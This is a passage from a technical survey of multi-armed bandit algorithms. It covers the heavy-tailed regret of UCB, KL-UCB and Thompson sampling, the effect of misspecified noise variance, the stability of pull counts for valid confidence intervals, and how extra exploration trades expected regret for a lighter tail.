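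A run of failures at the start shows why. Suppose the better drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the other cures 68 per cent. If the better drug fails n times in a row, KL-UCB does not try it again until about patient (1/0.32)ⁿ. When results are independent, the chance of n failures is 0.2ⁿ, which gives the exponent of 1.41. If a failure is followed by another failure half the time, the chance is roughly 0.5ⁿ and the exponent is about 0.61. The exponent drops below 1 when the chance of a second failure exceeds 0.32, the worse drug's failure rate. Less dependence between results is therefore enough to bring it below 1 when the two drugs are more alike.

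These results assume that an arm's reward process moves forward only when the algorithm pulls that arm. This suits a drug that doctors use batch by batch, where one bad batch affects several consecutive doses, but not a drug whose effect varies with the season. In a bad run, the algorithm pulls the best arm less and less often, so seasonal correlation between those pulls would mostly fade.

### Assuming more noise than there is

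One remedy is to assume a variance that is certainly too high. Assuming a variance σ² that is twice the true variance σ₀² raises the exponent, σ²/σ₀², to 2. But this adds exploration to every run, because UCB pulls a worse arm about 2σ² ln T / Δ² times, which is proportional to the assumed variance. Fan and Glynn use the same idea to make KL-UCB more robust.

Assuming a variance large enough to be safe sometimes adds very little regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, a variance of 1/4 is always safe. In the trial with cure rates of 60 and 50 per cent, UCB with that variance gives the worse drug to about 691 patients in a million, compared with 677 for KL-UCB, and its tail exponent is about 1.7, compared with 1.32 for KL-UCB. But for adverts with click rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the same precaution multiplies the regret by about sixteen.

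When rewards have no known limit, as with insurance claims or investment returns, any guess at the sub-Gaussian variance may be too low. A very high guess makes this less likely, but a guess a hundred times too high means about a hundred times the regret in a long run. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that the variance of the data is only a lower limit on the sub-Gaussian variance, so an estimate based on it will generally be too small. For the treatment with a 99 per cent cure rate, the variance is 0.0099, but the smallest valid sub-Gaussian variance is about 0.107.

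### No bound on the noise, no logarithmic regret

*Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) proves that an algorithm cannot keep logarithmic regret without a bound. It considers four classes of reward distributions: all bounded ones, all sub-Gaussian ones, all sub-exponential ones (whose tails may be somewhat heavier), and all those with a finite average of |X|^(1+ε) for some ε > 0. Each distribution in the first class has its own limits, but no single limit covers the whole class. If an algorithm is consistent over any of these classes, its expected regret divided by log T goes to infinity in every environment with a worse arm.

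The reason is that a tiny chance of a huge prize can turn a worse arm into the best one while adding almost nothing to the divergence, which is also why Panda and Agrawal restricted their classes of rewards. The proof shows that this works even when every distribution is bounded, because the prize can be finite and still as large as necessary. Over a million steps, ruling out a prize with a 0.1 per cent chance takes about 13,800 pulls. The class contains rarer, larger prizes that would take more, so no fixed multiple of log T is enough.

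So a UCB algorithm with logarithmic regret for all sub-Gaussian rewards of variance 1 must be inconsistent in at least one environment in the wider class. The theorem does not identify which environments. Fan and Glynn's more specific results give the growth rate of regret in each environment and apply even if all rewards are normal.

Ashutosh and colleagues then showed that regret need only grow slightly faster than log T. Their first algorithm, R-UCB, uses the bonus

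√(f(t) ln t / n),

where f is a function that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. It amounts to UCB with an assumed variance of f(t)/2, which eventually exceeds any true variance. For sub-Gaussian rewards, once t is large enough, the expected regret is at most the sum over the worse arms of

4 f(t) ln t / Δ + 4Δ.

How large t must be depends on the unknown noise, because the proof requires f(t) to exceed 8σ². With f(t) = ln t, this takes about 3,000 steps when σ = 1, but about 8 × 10¹³ when σ = 2. This condition is conservative, since with σ = 2 the assumed variance reaches the true variance at about step 3,000. With f(t) = (ln t)² and σ = 2, the condition holds after about 290 steps, but the regret bound at a million steps is about fourteen times as large as with f(t) = ln t.

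The second algorithm, R-UCB-G, handles heavy-tailed rewards by leaving any reward whose absolute value exceeds f(t) out of the average. It requires only that |X|^(1+ε) have a finite mean for some ε > 0, which need not be known. Its guarantee holds only once ln f(t) exceeds 2/Δ, which can take extremely long. With f(t) = (ln t)² and a gap Δ of 0.1, it takes more than 10^9,500 steps. This is a weakness of the guarantee and may not reflect how the algorithm behaves, since the term responsible for it adds the same amount to every arm's index and never changes which arm ranks first.

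A rough guess about the noise helps in the early stages, and the algorithm remains consistent even if the guess is wrong. Ashutosh and colleagues tested two versions of R-UCB on normal arms with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 10. One version used f(t) = 512 + ln t, which builds in a guess of 8 for the standard deviation, and the other used f(t) = ln t. Over 200 runs, the version with the guess had lower average regret. Without the guess, the assumed variance would be only about 5 after 10,000 steps, while the better arm's true variance was 100, so that version was bound to abandon the better arm often. In a separate test with less noise, a slower-growing f gave lower regret at every horizon, although in theory it might have done worse in short runs.

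### What an algorithm can learn about the noise

Ashutosh and colleagues' theorem depends on how broad a range of reward distributions is possible. If all rewards are normal and only the means and variances are unknown, an algorithm can still have logarithmic regret. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates each arm's variance from its rewards and attains the lower bound on expected regret.

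However, Fan and Glynn show that the exponent is still 1 for an algorithm that learns the variance, so the tail is no lighter. In the disastrous start, the best arm's first rewards now have to be close together as well as low, so that the algorithm also underestimates the variance. Over a million steps, about six rewards that average 1 below the second arm's mean and have a standard deviation of 0.1 are enough for the algorithm to drop the best arm, compared with about 28 if it is given the true variance of 1.

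A weaker assumption than normality can also be enough. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, study algorithms that know neither the variance nor which moments of the rewards are finite. Their condition concerns only the best arm. Remove any set of its rewards with total probability p, where p is at most some q, and let b be the resulting loss of mean, weighted by the probability 1 − p of the rewards that remain. Let v be the variance of those remaining rewards, multiplied by the same probability. The arm is visible if

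b ≤ a√(p v)

for a fixed constant a. After about 1/p pulls, the removed rewards will often not have appeared yet, and √(p v) is roughly the uncertainty in the average at that point. The condition therefore requires the unseen part of the mean to be no more than a fixed multiple of the uncertainty that the data already show. An arm that pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0 fails the test if q is at least 0.001, because until the prize appears, its rewards do not vary at all.

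Given a and q, Do and Nguyen's algorithm has logarithmic expected regret whenever the best arm is visible and every arm has a finite mean. A single choice of a and q covers every symmetric distribution with a finite mean, including normal distributions of any variance, so the algorithm avoids the power-law regret that assuming the wrong variance causes. But with these inputs, it starts a run of a million steps by pulling each arm about 3,100 times. The constants in its regret bound are also so large that the bound exceeds the length of the run when the noise is as large as the gap. If a and q are unknown as well, no algorithm has logarithmic regret in every environment with a visible best arm.

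Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, determined what an algorithm can achieve without any such condition. Let F be its worst-case regret in units of the noise scale, and D its regret in a fixed environment relative to the sum of the gaps. If the average of X² is finite but has no known bound, then for large T

D × F² ≥ cT²

for some constant c > 0. An algorithm with equal growth rates for both can do no better than T^(2/3), and Genalti and Metelli's own algorithm attains this up to logarithmic factors. If D is only slightly more than log T, F must be almost proportional to T. The near-logarithmic regret of R-UCB-G therefore has a cost that its guarantee for fixed environments does not show: for every horizon there are environments in which it loses a large share of the possible reward.

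Bounded rewards with an unknown range are easier to handle. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) showed in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm can have worst-case regret of order √(KT ln K) times the range without knowing the range. Genalti and Metelli attribute the difference to the rare, arbitrarily large rewards that a finite variance still allows.

Noise of unknown size is difficult to handle because the algorithm must choose which arm to observe. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) studies a broker who sets prices for buyers and sellers. If the broker learns the relevant values after every round, whatever price was set, an algorithm given no information about the size of the noise can match the regret rate of one given that information.

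## How UCB and Thompson sampling divide trials between nearly equal arms

The tail exponents in the previous sections apply to a fixed gap and a growing horizon, so the algorithm eventually has enough data to identify the best arm. When two arms are equally good, or too close for the data to separate before the run ends, UCB gives each about half the pulls. Thompson sampling may give one arm nearly all the pulls in one run and hardly any in the next, however long the runs are. The split has little effect on expected regret, because each wrong pull adds little or none, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the data afterwards.

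### UCB's shares settle to fixed values

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied UCB with two arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and the bonus √(ρ ln t / n) for a constant ρ above 1. They proved that each arm's share of the pulls converges to a constant as T grows, whether the gap is fixed, shrinking or zero.

UCB always pulls the arm with the higher index, so the two indices stay close together. The worse arm's larger bonus must then make up for its lower mean. If λ is the best arm's share, this requires

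√(ρ ln T / T) × (1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ) = Δ.

The solution tends to one half if the gap shrinks faster than √(ln T / T), and to 1 if the gap shrinks more slowly or not at all. The table gives solutions to the equation for ρ = 2 and a million steps.

| Gap | Best arm's share | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 57% | 433 |
| 0.007 | 83% | 1,186 |
| 0.01 | 89% | 1,138 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 249 |

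UCB's regret peaks at a gap of about 0.007. Kalvit and Zeevi showed that the peak is about 0.32√(T ln T) for ρ = 2, so the extra factor of √ln T over the optimal order √T is real and not just a weakness of earlier proofs.

The equation ignores the noise in the two averages, which is justified only for very large T. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the noise stays below roughly √(ln ln T / T), while the bonuses are of order √(ln T / T), so the ratio of bonus to noise grows extremely slowly. Suppose two drugs both cure half of their patients. UCB reaches a 60:40 split after a million patients if the observed cure rates differ by about 0.0015, which is only 1.5 standard errors. By this rough estimate, the standard deviation of a drug's share of patients is 7 percentage points after a million patients, compared with 8 after 10,000.

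Kalvit and Zeevi simulated UCB on two equal arms in 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each. Across runs, each arm's share of the pulls formed a bell curve around one half. The shares converge slowly, which they suspect led earlier researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the shares have no fixed limit. They also proved that with more than two arms, the arms tied for best get equal shares if ρ, which scales UCB's exploration bonus, is large enough.

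### Thompson sampling can leave the split to chance

Under Thompson sampling, an arm's share of the trials in the same simulation ranged from almost none to almost all. Kalvit and Zeevi explained this by proving results for two extreme cases, both with uniform priors.

In the first case, every pull of either arm succeeds. After n₁ pulls of the first arm and n₂ of the second, Thompson sampling picks the first arm next with probability

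(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

After nine pulls of one arm and one of the other, the arm with nine is 83 per cent likely to get the next pull, because its distribution is concentrated near 1 while the other arm's is wide and mostly yields lower draws. An early lead makes further pulls of the same arm more likely. Over a whole run of T pulls, each arm's total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to T, and in one run in ten, one arm gets at least 95 per cent of the pulls.

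In the second case, every pull fails. The wider distribution then yields the higher draws, so the arm with less data is more likely to get the next pull, and each arm's share of pulls tends to one half. Kalvit and Zeevi call the uneven outcome incomplete learning, Rothschild's term for what happens when a seller settles on the wrong price. Here neither arm is better, so the algorithm loses no reward by failing to learn that the arms are equal.

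Real rewards fall between these extremes. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, give a formula for two equal arms, A and B, with normal rewards of variance 1. After t pulls, the probability that A gets the next one is

Φ(√(N_B/t) W_A − √(N_A/t) W_B),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of pulls so far, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and W_A and W_B are the errors of the two averages, measured in standard errors. The errors themselves shrink as data accumulate, but W_A and W_B do not. If both arms have had equally many pulls, and A's average is one standard error too high while B's is one too low, A gets the next pull with probability 92 per cent.

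Thompson sampling's draws spread over about one standard error, which is also the size of the noise in the arms' average rewards, so this noise keeps influencing the choice of arm. UCB's bonus is √(2 ln T) standard errors, about 5.3 when T is one million steps, so the noise has less and less influence as T grows.

Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved that under Thompson sampling with normal draws, an arm's number of pulls becomes predictable as T grows if the arm is worse than the best or is the only best arm. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls have a random limit whose distribution depends only on the number of tied arms. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps with two arms. With a gap of 1, the worse arm's pulls clustered around the predicted number. With no gap, each arm's share of the pulls was spread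 almost evenly between 0 and 1 across runs.

### Diffusion limits

To approximate a run in which the gap is small but not zero, researchers let the gap shrink with the horizon T, as Δ = c/√T for a constant c, so that the arms are no easier to tell apart in a long run than in a short one. They measure time as a fraction of the run and regret in units of √T. As T grows, the accumulated noise in the rewards approaches Brownian motion, the continuous random path that a random walk with many tiny steps resembles. The resulting description of the whole run is called a diffusion limit.

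For UCB, the limit is simple because each arm gets half the pulls. Kalvit and Zeevi count the noise in the rewards as part of regret, and for that version they proved

regret / √T → c/2 + √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two arms' rewards. The term c/2 is the cost of spending half the run on the worse arm. All the spread comes from the second term, the noise that regret as defined in this report leaves out. For a million patients, a gap of 0.001 and cure rates near one half, the limit is a regret of 500 in almost every run, plus noise with a standard deviation of 500. The table's figure for this gap is 433, which shows again how slowly UCB approaches its limit.

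The limit for Thompson sampling is a stochastic differential equation in which each arm's pull rate depends on the noise so far. The worse arm's share of pulls therefore stays random, and so does regret, which is c√T times that share. In the same example, regret can end up anywhere between 0 and 1,000. Fan and Glynn, in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021), and Kuang and Wager, in *Weak Signal Asymptotics for Sequentially Randomized Experiments* (2021), derived such limits independently. Kuang and Wager's method covers a broad class of randomized algorithms. Fan and Glynn's also covers rewards correlated over time. They found that many versions of Thompson sampling, designed for different kinds of reward, have the same limit as the version for normal rewards.

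They also found that wrong assumptions about the noise worsen performance only gradually when the gap is c/√T, whereas at a fixed gap even a slight underestimate of the variance makes the algorithm inconsistent. With a gap of c/√T, the algorithm often misidentifies the best arm even when its assumptions are correct, and doing so adds at most c√T to the regret.

### Why confidence intervals need predictable pull counts

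After a trial, doctors usually want to estimate how well each drug works. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is valid for large samples if the sample size does not depend on the results, but a bandit algorithm sets each drug's sample size based on the results.

Tze Leung Lai and Ching-Zong Wei gave a condition in 1982 under which the ordinary interval still works. An algorithm is stable if, for every arm i, there is a non-random number nᵢ(T), growing without limit, such that

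Nᵢ(T) / nᵢ(T) → 1 in probability as T → ∞.

In other words, the number of pulls may be random, but in nearly all long runs it is close to a value that someone who knew the environment could have calculated in advance. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why this is enough. The error of an arm's average, in standard errors, is the product of

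√(nᵢ(T) / Nᵢ(T)) and (sum of the arm's noise) / (σ√nᵢ(T)).

Stability makes the first factor tend to 1. The accumulated variance of the second factor, Nᵢ(T)/nᵢ(T), also tends to 1, so the second factor is approximately normal by a central limit theorem for sequentially gathered data.

Without stability, the averages tend to be too low, because underestimates last longer than overestimates, as they do in runs of large regret. Han simulated the resulting distribution for Thompson sampling with two equal arms. The middle 95 per cent of standardized errors ran from −2.57 to 1.90, instead of the normal distribution's −1.96 to 1.96, and the median was −0.22. These figures imply that an ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true mean about 10 per cent of the time, mostly by being too low. Han proposes using the simulated distribution instead of the normal one, which works if the experimenter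 knows which arms tie for best. Trials are often run to find that out.

Kalvit and Zeevi give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their means are equal. An experimenter runs a bandit algorithm and then tests whether the means differ. With UCB, the distribution of the test statistic was close to normal over 20,000 simulated runs. With Thompson sampling, it was far from normal, so a standard test could produce false positives more often than its stated error rate.

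### Which algorithms are stable

Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that UCB is stable for any fixed number of arms, including ties. With the bonus √(2 ln T / n), the number of pulls of arm i is approximately

(1/√n* + Δᵢ/√(2 ln T))⁻²,

where n* is the number of pulls of a best arm, chosen so that all the counts add up to T. This extends the balance between indices to more than two arms. Ordinary confidence intervals are therefore valid for data from UCB. They are not valid for every algorithm that keeps exploring. Khamaru and Zhang also simulated an algorithm that usually picks the arm with the highest average but makes a random choice a tenth of the time. With two equal arms, its standardized averages were visibly not normal.

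According to Han, later work by Han, Khamaru and Zhang showed that a bonus of q standard errors is enough for stability if q grows faster than √(ln ln T), the scale of the largest fluctuations in the averages. UCB's q of √(2 ln T) meets this condition, but some algorithms with better worst-case regret do not. One of them, MOSS, uses the bonus

√(max(0, ln(T/(Kn))) / n),

which removes the extra factor of √ln T from UCB's worst-case regret. Consider a million steps and two arms with normal rewards of variance 1. After 250,000 pulls of an arm, its MOSS bonus is 0.0017, less than the standard error of 0.002. UCB's bonus is 0.0105. After 500,000 pulls, the MOSS bonus is zero.

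Praharaj and Khamaru proved that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable when all arms are equal. Their proof is by contradiction. If one of these algorithms were stable with two arms, each arm would have about half the pulls so far when the run was a quarter complete. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, one arm's index would by then be below a level just under the common mean, while the other's would stay above that level until the end. The algorithm would give every remaining pull to the second arm, which would finish with at least three quarters of the total, contradicting stability. In simulations of 10,000 steps, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true mean too often under all nine algorithms.

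They left open whether any algorithm of this kind could be both stable and worst-case optimal. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) proves that a stable algorithm cannot achieve expected regret of order √T, though stability is possible if regret is larger by a factor of a power of log T.

Chen and Lu showed that worst-case regret times the worst-case standard deviation of pull counts is at least of order T^(3/2), which creates a tradeoff between the two. UCB matches this bound, by the rough estimate above: its worst-case regret is √ln T times the optimal order, and its pull counts have a standard deviation of order T/√ln T. Chen and Lu also showed that a faster-growing bonus moves UCB along this tradeoff, making its pull counts less variable and its regret higher.

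*Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, 2026) extended the bound to every finite horizon and showed that its constant need not depend on the number of arms, K. It also gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of log K of the bound. The algorithm replaces each arm's UCB index with the lowest value the index has had after any of that arm's pulls, and adds a term that falls with every further pull, so an arm's index can only fall as the arm is pulled more. Changing a single reward therefore has a limited effect on the final pull counts, which bounds their variance.

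A small change makes Thompson sampling stable. Halder and colleagues multiply the variance of its draws by a factor that grows slowly with T. In Yan and Zhong's formula, this divides the expression inside Φ by the square root of the factor, so the probability of choosing either of two equal arms moves towards one half. Halder and colleagues proved stability when at most two arms tie for best, and Yan and Zhong then proved it for any number of ties, even if the factor grows more slowly than ln ln T. They also showed that adding a bonus slightly larger than UCB's to each draw has the same effect.

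The factor also increases the number of pulls of the worse arms, roughly in proportion to its size. Yan and Zhong tested the factor (1 + ln ln T)² in 5,000 runs with six arms, three of them tied for best. With this factor, 95 per cent intervals covered the true mean close to 95 per cent of the time. At a million steps the factor is 13, and the limit formula implies about eleven times as many pulls of each worse arm. In their simulations, regret increased less than the theoretical bounds suggest.

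### When an uneven split does harm

An uneven split between two equally good adverts loses a website no clicks, but in a vaccine trial it can ruin the comparison. Suppose 10,000 people take part, two vaccines each protect half of the people who receive them, and the fraction given the first vaccine is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There is then a 2 per cent chance that one vaccine goes to at most 100 people. Its measured protection rate would have a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under an even split. Even with a corrected confidence interval, the trial would provide little information about that vaccine.

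Kalvit and Zeevi's other example is a platform that assigns similar tasks to workers. Two equally good workers may reasonably expect similar amounts of work. Thompson sampling gives them equal work on average over many runs, but in a single run one may get almost none. The platform's customers would not notice, because both workers do the job equally well.

### Stable pull counts and heavy tails

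UCB is stable, but its regret at a fixed gap still has a heavy tail, so stability does not prevent disastrous runs. Stability, like the bell curve for regret, describes typical runs. Disastrous runs are far too rare to affect each arm's typical share of trials or the validity of a 95 per cent interval.

Han also shows that if Thompson sampling draws from a distribution with a lighter upper tail than the normal, the typical number of pulls of a worse arm can grow arbitrarily slowly and still be stable. But an algorithm for which this number grows more slowly than log T explores too little to be consistent. It has low regret in almost every run, but in some environments the rare runs in which it abandons the best arm make its expected regret grow like a power of T.

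When the arms are equal, Thompson sampling's split is unstable but its regret is always zero, so an unstable split does not imply heavy-tailed regret. Inflating the variance of Thompson sampling's draws makes the split more stable. It also makes very large regret less likely at a fixed gap, because assuming more noise than there is raises the tail exponent.

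## Extra exploration that makes the tail fall faster

An algorithm that explores more than the Lai-Robbins bound requires is less likely to abandon the best arm. Exploring 1 + b times as much, for any b > 0, raises the tail exponent to at least 1 + b. Expected regret increases by the same factor but stays logarithmic.

### An upper bound on the tail

Audibert and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in 2007. They studied UCB-V, a version of UCB that estimates each arm's variance from its rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, its bonus is

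√(2Vζ ln t / n) + 3ζ ln t / n,

where V is the variance of the arm's n rewards so far and ζ sets the amount of exploration. For ζ above 1, they proved that expected regret is logarithmic and that regret exceeds x with a probability of at most about x^(−ζ), once x is above a certain multiple of log T. They advised anyone worried about risk to explore more.

The same three researchers published a related result for ordinary UCB in 2009. As Salomon and Audibert describe it, when UCB uses the bonus √(ρ ln t / n), the probability that its regret exceeds a large multiple of ln T is at most of order 1/(ln T)^(2ρ−1). Raising ρ from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the bound from order 1/(ln T)³ to order 1/(ln T)⁷.

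Upper bounds alone cannot show that the extra exploration affects the tail. For example, bounds of 1/x at one setting and 1/x² at another are compatible with a true tail of 1/x² at both, in which case the extra exploration would have no effect. The 2007 paper established that the tail is polynomial whenever the best arm can give a reward below the second arm's mean, but it did not determine the exponent. Fan and Glynn point out that settling the trade-off requires lower bounds on the tail, which their change of measure provides.

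### Dividing the divergence by 1 + b

Fan and Glynn's algorithm, b-robustified KL-UCB, differs from KL-UCB in one place:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. At each later step t, take each arm's average m and number of pulls n, and find the highest mean z for which KL(m, z)/(1 + b) is at most ln(1 + t(ln t)²)/n.
3. Pull the arm with the highest z.

With b = 0 this is KL-UCB, apart from a slightly different threshold that does not affect the exponent. For normal rewards, the change multiplies the bonus by √(1 + b), which is the same as assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ² instead of σ². For cure-or-failure rewards, the cure rate determines the variance, so the variance cannot be raised separately, but dividing the divergence still works.

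In the trial of two drugs, n failures in a row now keep drug A out until about patient 2^(n/(1+b)). With b = 1, 20 failures in a row keep it out until about patient 1,000 instead of patient 1,000,000. Keeping it out for the whole trial takes about 40 failures in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 8 quadrillion. However, the number of patients who get drug B rises from 677 to about 1,350, so the expected regret rises from about 68 cures to 135.

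The general proof also needs little change. After x pulls of drug B, A's index can be as low as B's mean only if A's rewards give evidence of at least (1 + b) ln x against that mean, instead of ln x. The chance of such a bad start is therefore at most x^(−(1+b)κ), where κ is KL-UCB's own exponent. The exponent in the lower bound is also multiplied by 1 + b, because the algorithm now pulls A 1 + b times as often in the environment where A is worse. The tail exponent is therefore exactly (1 + b)κ, which is at least 1 + b in every environment of the family because κ is never below 1.

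Fan and Glynn prove that this minimum also holds outside the family. The version for normal rewards covers every sub-Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and the version for cures and failures covers every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1.

Some familiar algorithms already have such a margin. For rewards between 0 and 1, UCB commonly uses the bonus √(2 ln t / n), which amounts to assuming a variance of 1. That is four times 1/4, the value that is always safe for such rewards, so this version of UCB corresponds to b = 3 and has a tail exponent of at least 4. In the drug trial, it gives drug B to about 2,760 patients, roughly four times as many as KL-UCB does.

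### A million steps with b = 1

For normal rewards with the correct variance, b = 1 raises the exponent from 1 to 2. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the chance of regret proportional to T over a million steps from about one in 10⁶ to one in 10¹². The table gives exact figures for a gap of 0.5, a variance of 1 and the simple threshold ln t. These figures cover only the most likely failure, in which the first reward from the best arm is so low that the algorithm never tries that arm again.

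| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 1 | 2 |
| How far the first reward must fall below the second arm's mean | 5.26 | 7.43 |
| Chance of such a reward | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 940 trillion |
| Usual number of wrong pulls | 111 | 221 |
| Expected regret | 55 | 111 |

The disaster becomes about four million times less likely, more than the factor of a million that the exponents imply. But typical runs also pull the worse arm twice as often, so regret rises in almost every run.

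The extra exploration also reduces the variance of regret. Runs with regret proportional to T add about T² × T^(−(1+b)), or T^(1−b), to the average squared regret, which no longer grows as a power of T at b = 1. In this example, a disastrous first reward contributes about 1,070 to the average squared regret without the extra exploration and less than 0.001 with it.

Extra exploration adds little to expected regret when the arms are too close to tell apart within the run, because the algorithm already splits its pulls between them. The balance between UCB's indices implies that the highest expected regret over all gaps rises only by a factor of √(1 + b), or about 41 per cent when b = 1, which doubles the exploration.

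### Why no algorithm can do it more cheaply

Fan and Glynn's Proposition 6 shows that the factor 1 + b is the lowest possible price. Suppose that, in every environment of a class, the probability that a worse arm gets more than any fixed fraction of the pulls falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on a logarithmic scale. Then for every worse arm i,

lim inf E[Nᵢ(T)] / log T ≥ (1 + b) / KL(μᵢ, μ*) as T → ∞.

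At b = 0, every consistent algorithm meets the condition, and the result is the Lai-Robbins bound. For classes in which the mean does not determine the distribution, the smallest divergence, KL_inf, replaces KL, as in that bound.

The proof adapts the earlier derivation of the Lai-Robbins bound from the tail. Let A be the worse arm, and suppose that at arbitrarily long horizons, with a probability of at least ε, the algorithm pulls A no more than

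(1 − ε)(1 + b) log T / KL(μ_A, μ_B)

times. This limit is 1 + b times the one in the earlier proof, and the same change of measure carries the factor into the exponent. In an environment where A's mean is just above B's, the algorithm therefore spends most of the run on the wrong arm with a probability of at least about T^(−(1−ε²)(1+b)). This falls more slowly than the condition allows, so the algorithm must have pulled A more often. Apart from the factor 1 + b, the only change is that the condition on the tail replaces consistency as the reason why A's number of pulls grows without limit, which the proof needs so that the average evidence per pull settles.

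The condition has to hold in every environment because the extra pulls of A add regret in environments where A is worse and protect the algorithm in others, where A is slightly better. An algorithm can have a high exponent in one particular trial without extra exploration, as KL-UCB does in the drug trial, where its exponent is 1.32. But KL-UCB's exponent approaches 1 as the cure rates approach each other, so it cannot guarantee an exponent above 1 across all trials.

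Robustified KL-UCB attains the bound exactly, because its expected number of pulls of a worse arm, divided by log T, converges to (1 + b)/KL. In the drug trial, each increase of 1 in the guaranteed exponent therefore puts about 677 more patients on drug B and makes a lost trial at least a million times as rare on a logarithmic scale.

### How much misspecification the margin absorbs

The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions about the noise, which can otherwise make expected regret grow like a power of T. If the algorithm assumes a variance of σ², its expected regret stays logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards with variance up to (1 + b)σ². For any true variance in this range, the expected number of wrong pulls is at most about (1 + b) log T / KL, where KL is calculated from the assumed variance.

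The part of the margin that offsets an underestimated variance does not also make the tail lighter. For normal rewards with assumed variance σ² and true variance σ₀², the tail exponent is (1 + b)σ²/σ₀². With b = 1, a true variance twice the assumed one reduces the exponent to 1, so expected regret is still logarithmic but the tail is as heavy as that of an optimized algorithm. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the exponent is 1/2 and expected regret grows about as fast as √T.

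The margin also allows for some correlation over time. Fan and Glynn consider rewards that are either a cure or a failure, where the chance of a cure depends on the arm's previous result. They calculate how much higher that chance can be after a cure than after a failure before logarithmic regret is no longer guaranteed.

| Exploration factor, 1 + b | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 |
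| 3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.82 |

These limits hold for all arms whose two chances lie between 5 and 95 per cent, so a particular trial may need less exploration. The earlier drug that cures 80 per cent of patients but follows half its failures with another failure has a 0.875 chance of a cure after a cure and a 0.5 chance after a failure. The difference is 0.375, for which the table gives a factor between 3 and 4. But against a drug that cures 68 per cent, KL-UCB's exponent was 0.61, so a factor of about 1.7 is enough to raise it above 1.

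Guarding against strong correlation between rewards takes much more exploration. For the AR(1) rewards described earlier, in which each reward depends on the last through a coefficient β, the tail exponent of KL-UCB is at most (1 − β)/(1 + β). Restoring an exponent of 1 therefore takes at least 3 times as much exploration at β = 0.5 and at least 19 times as much at β = 0.9. Fan and Glynn could not prove that these amounts are enough, because they have no matching upper bound on the tail for these rewards.

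### Simulated tails

Fan and Glynn tested the algorithm on two normal arms with a variance of 1 and a gap of 0.1, in runs of 7,000 steps. They set b to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and measured the exponent for numbers of wrong pulls between 5 and 95 per cent of the run. As that number grew, the measured exponents approached 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, as the theory predicts. Much larger values of b would be hard to test this way, because at b = 0.75 the exponent already implies that only about one run in 5 million is lost.

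In runs this short, the extra exploration adds fewer wrong pulls than the asymptotic factor implies. If we ignore the noise in the averages, balancing the indices gives about 750 wrong pulls at b = 0 and 1,050 at b = 0.75, an increase of 39 per cent instead of the asymptotic 75 per cent.

A second simulation used AR(1) rewards with β = 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 steps. Fan and Glynn set 1 + b to 1.1 times (1 + β)/(1 − β), aiming for an exponent of 1.1 in every case. This meant 1.1 times the usual exploration for independent rewards and 2.9 times for the most correlated ones. The measured exponents all settled slightly above 1.1, so the method appears to work for these rewards, though this has not been proved. However, Fan and Glynn chose b using the true value of β, which a user would rarely know.

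### Choosing b

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) proves that, for both UCB and Thompson sampling with two normal arms, assuming a variance that is too low does far more harm in a long run than assuming one that is too high.

A variance estimated from a small amount of earlier data is therefore a poor setting. The sample variance of 25 normal rewards falls below the true variance about 54 per cent of the time, and an algorithm that used it directly would then have an exponent below 1. Multiplying the estimate by 2.2, which corresponds to b = 1.2, raises it to at least the true variance 99 per cent of the time.

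Another approach is to choose the setting by simulation. The 2026 paper compares two methods. One fits a single simulator to earlier observations and picks the setting that performs best in it. The other uses many simulators, each fitted to a resampled copy of those observations. With 25 observations, a gap of 1, a noise standard deviation of 3 and runs of 5,000 steps, the second method chose higher exploration more often and had lower average regret.

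The tail stays heavy for any fixed b. When κ = 1, a run ten times as long is 10^(1+b) times less likely to be lost, so the probability of losing it still follows a power law. Making that probability exponentially small requires exploration that grows faster than log T.

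## Policies whose chance of large regret is exponentially small

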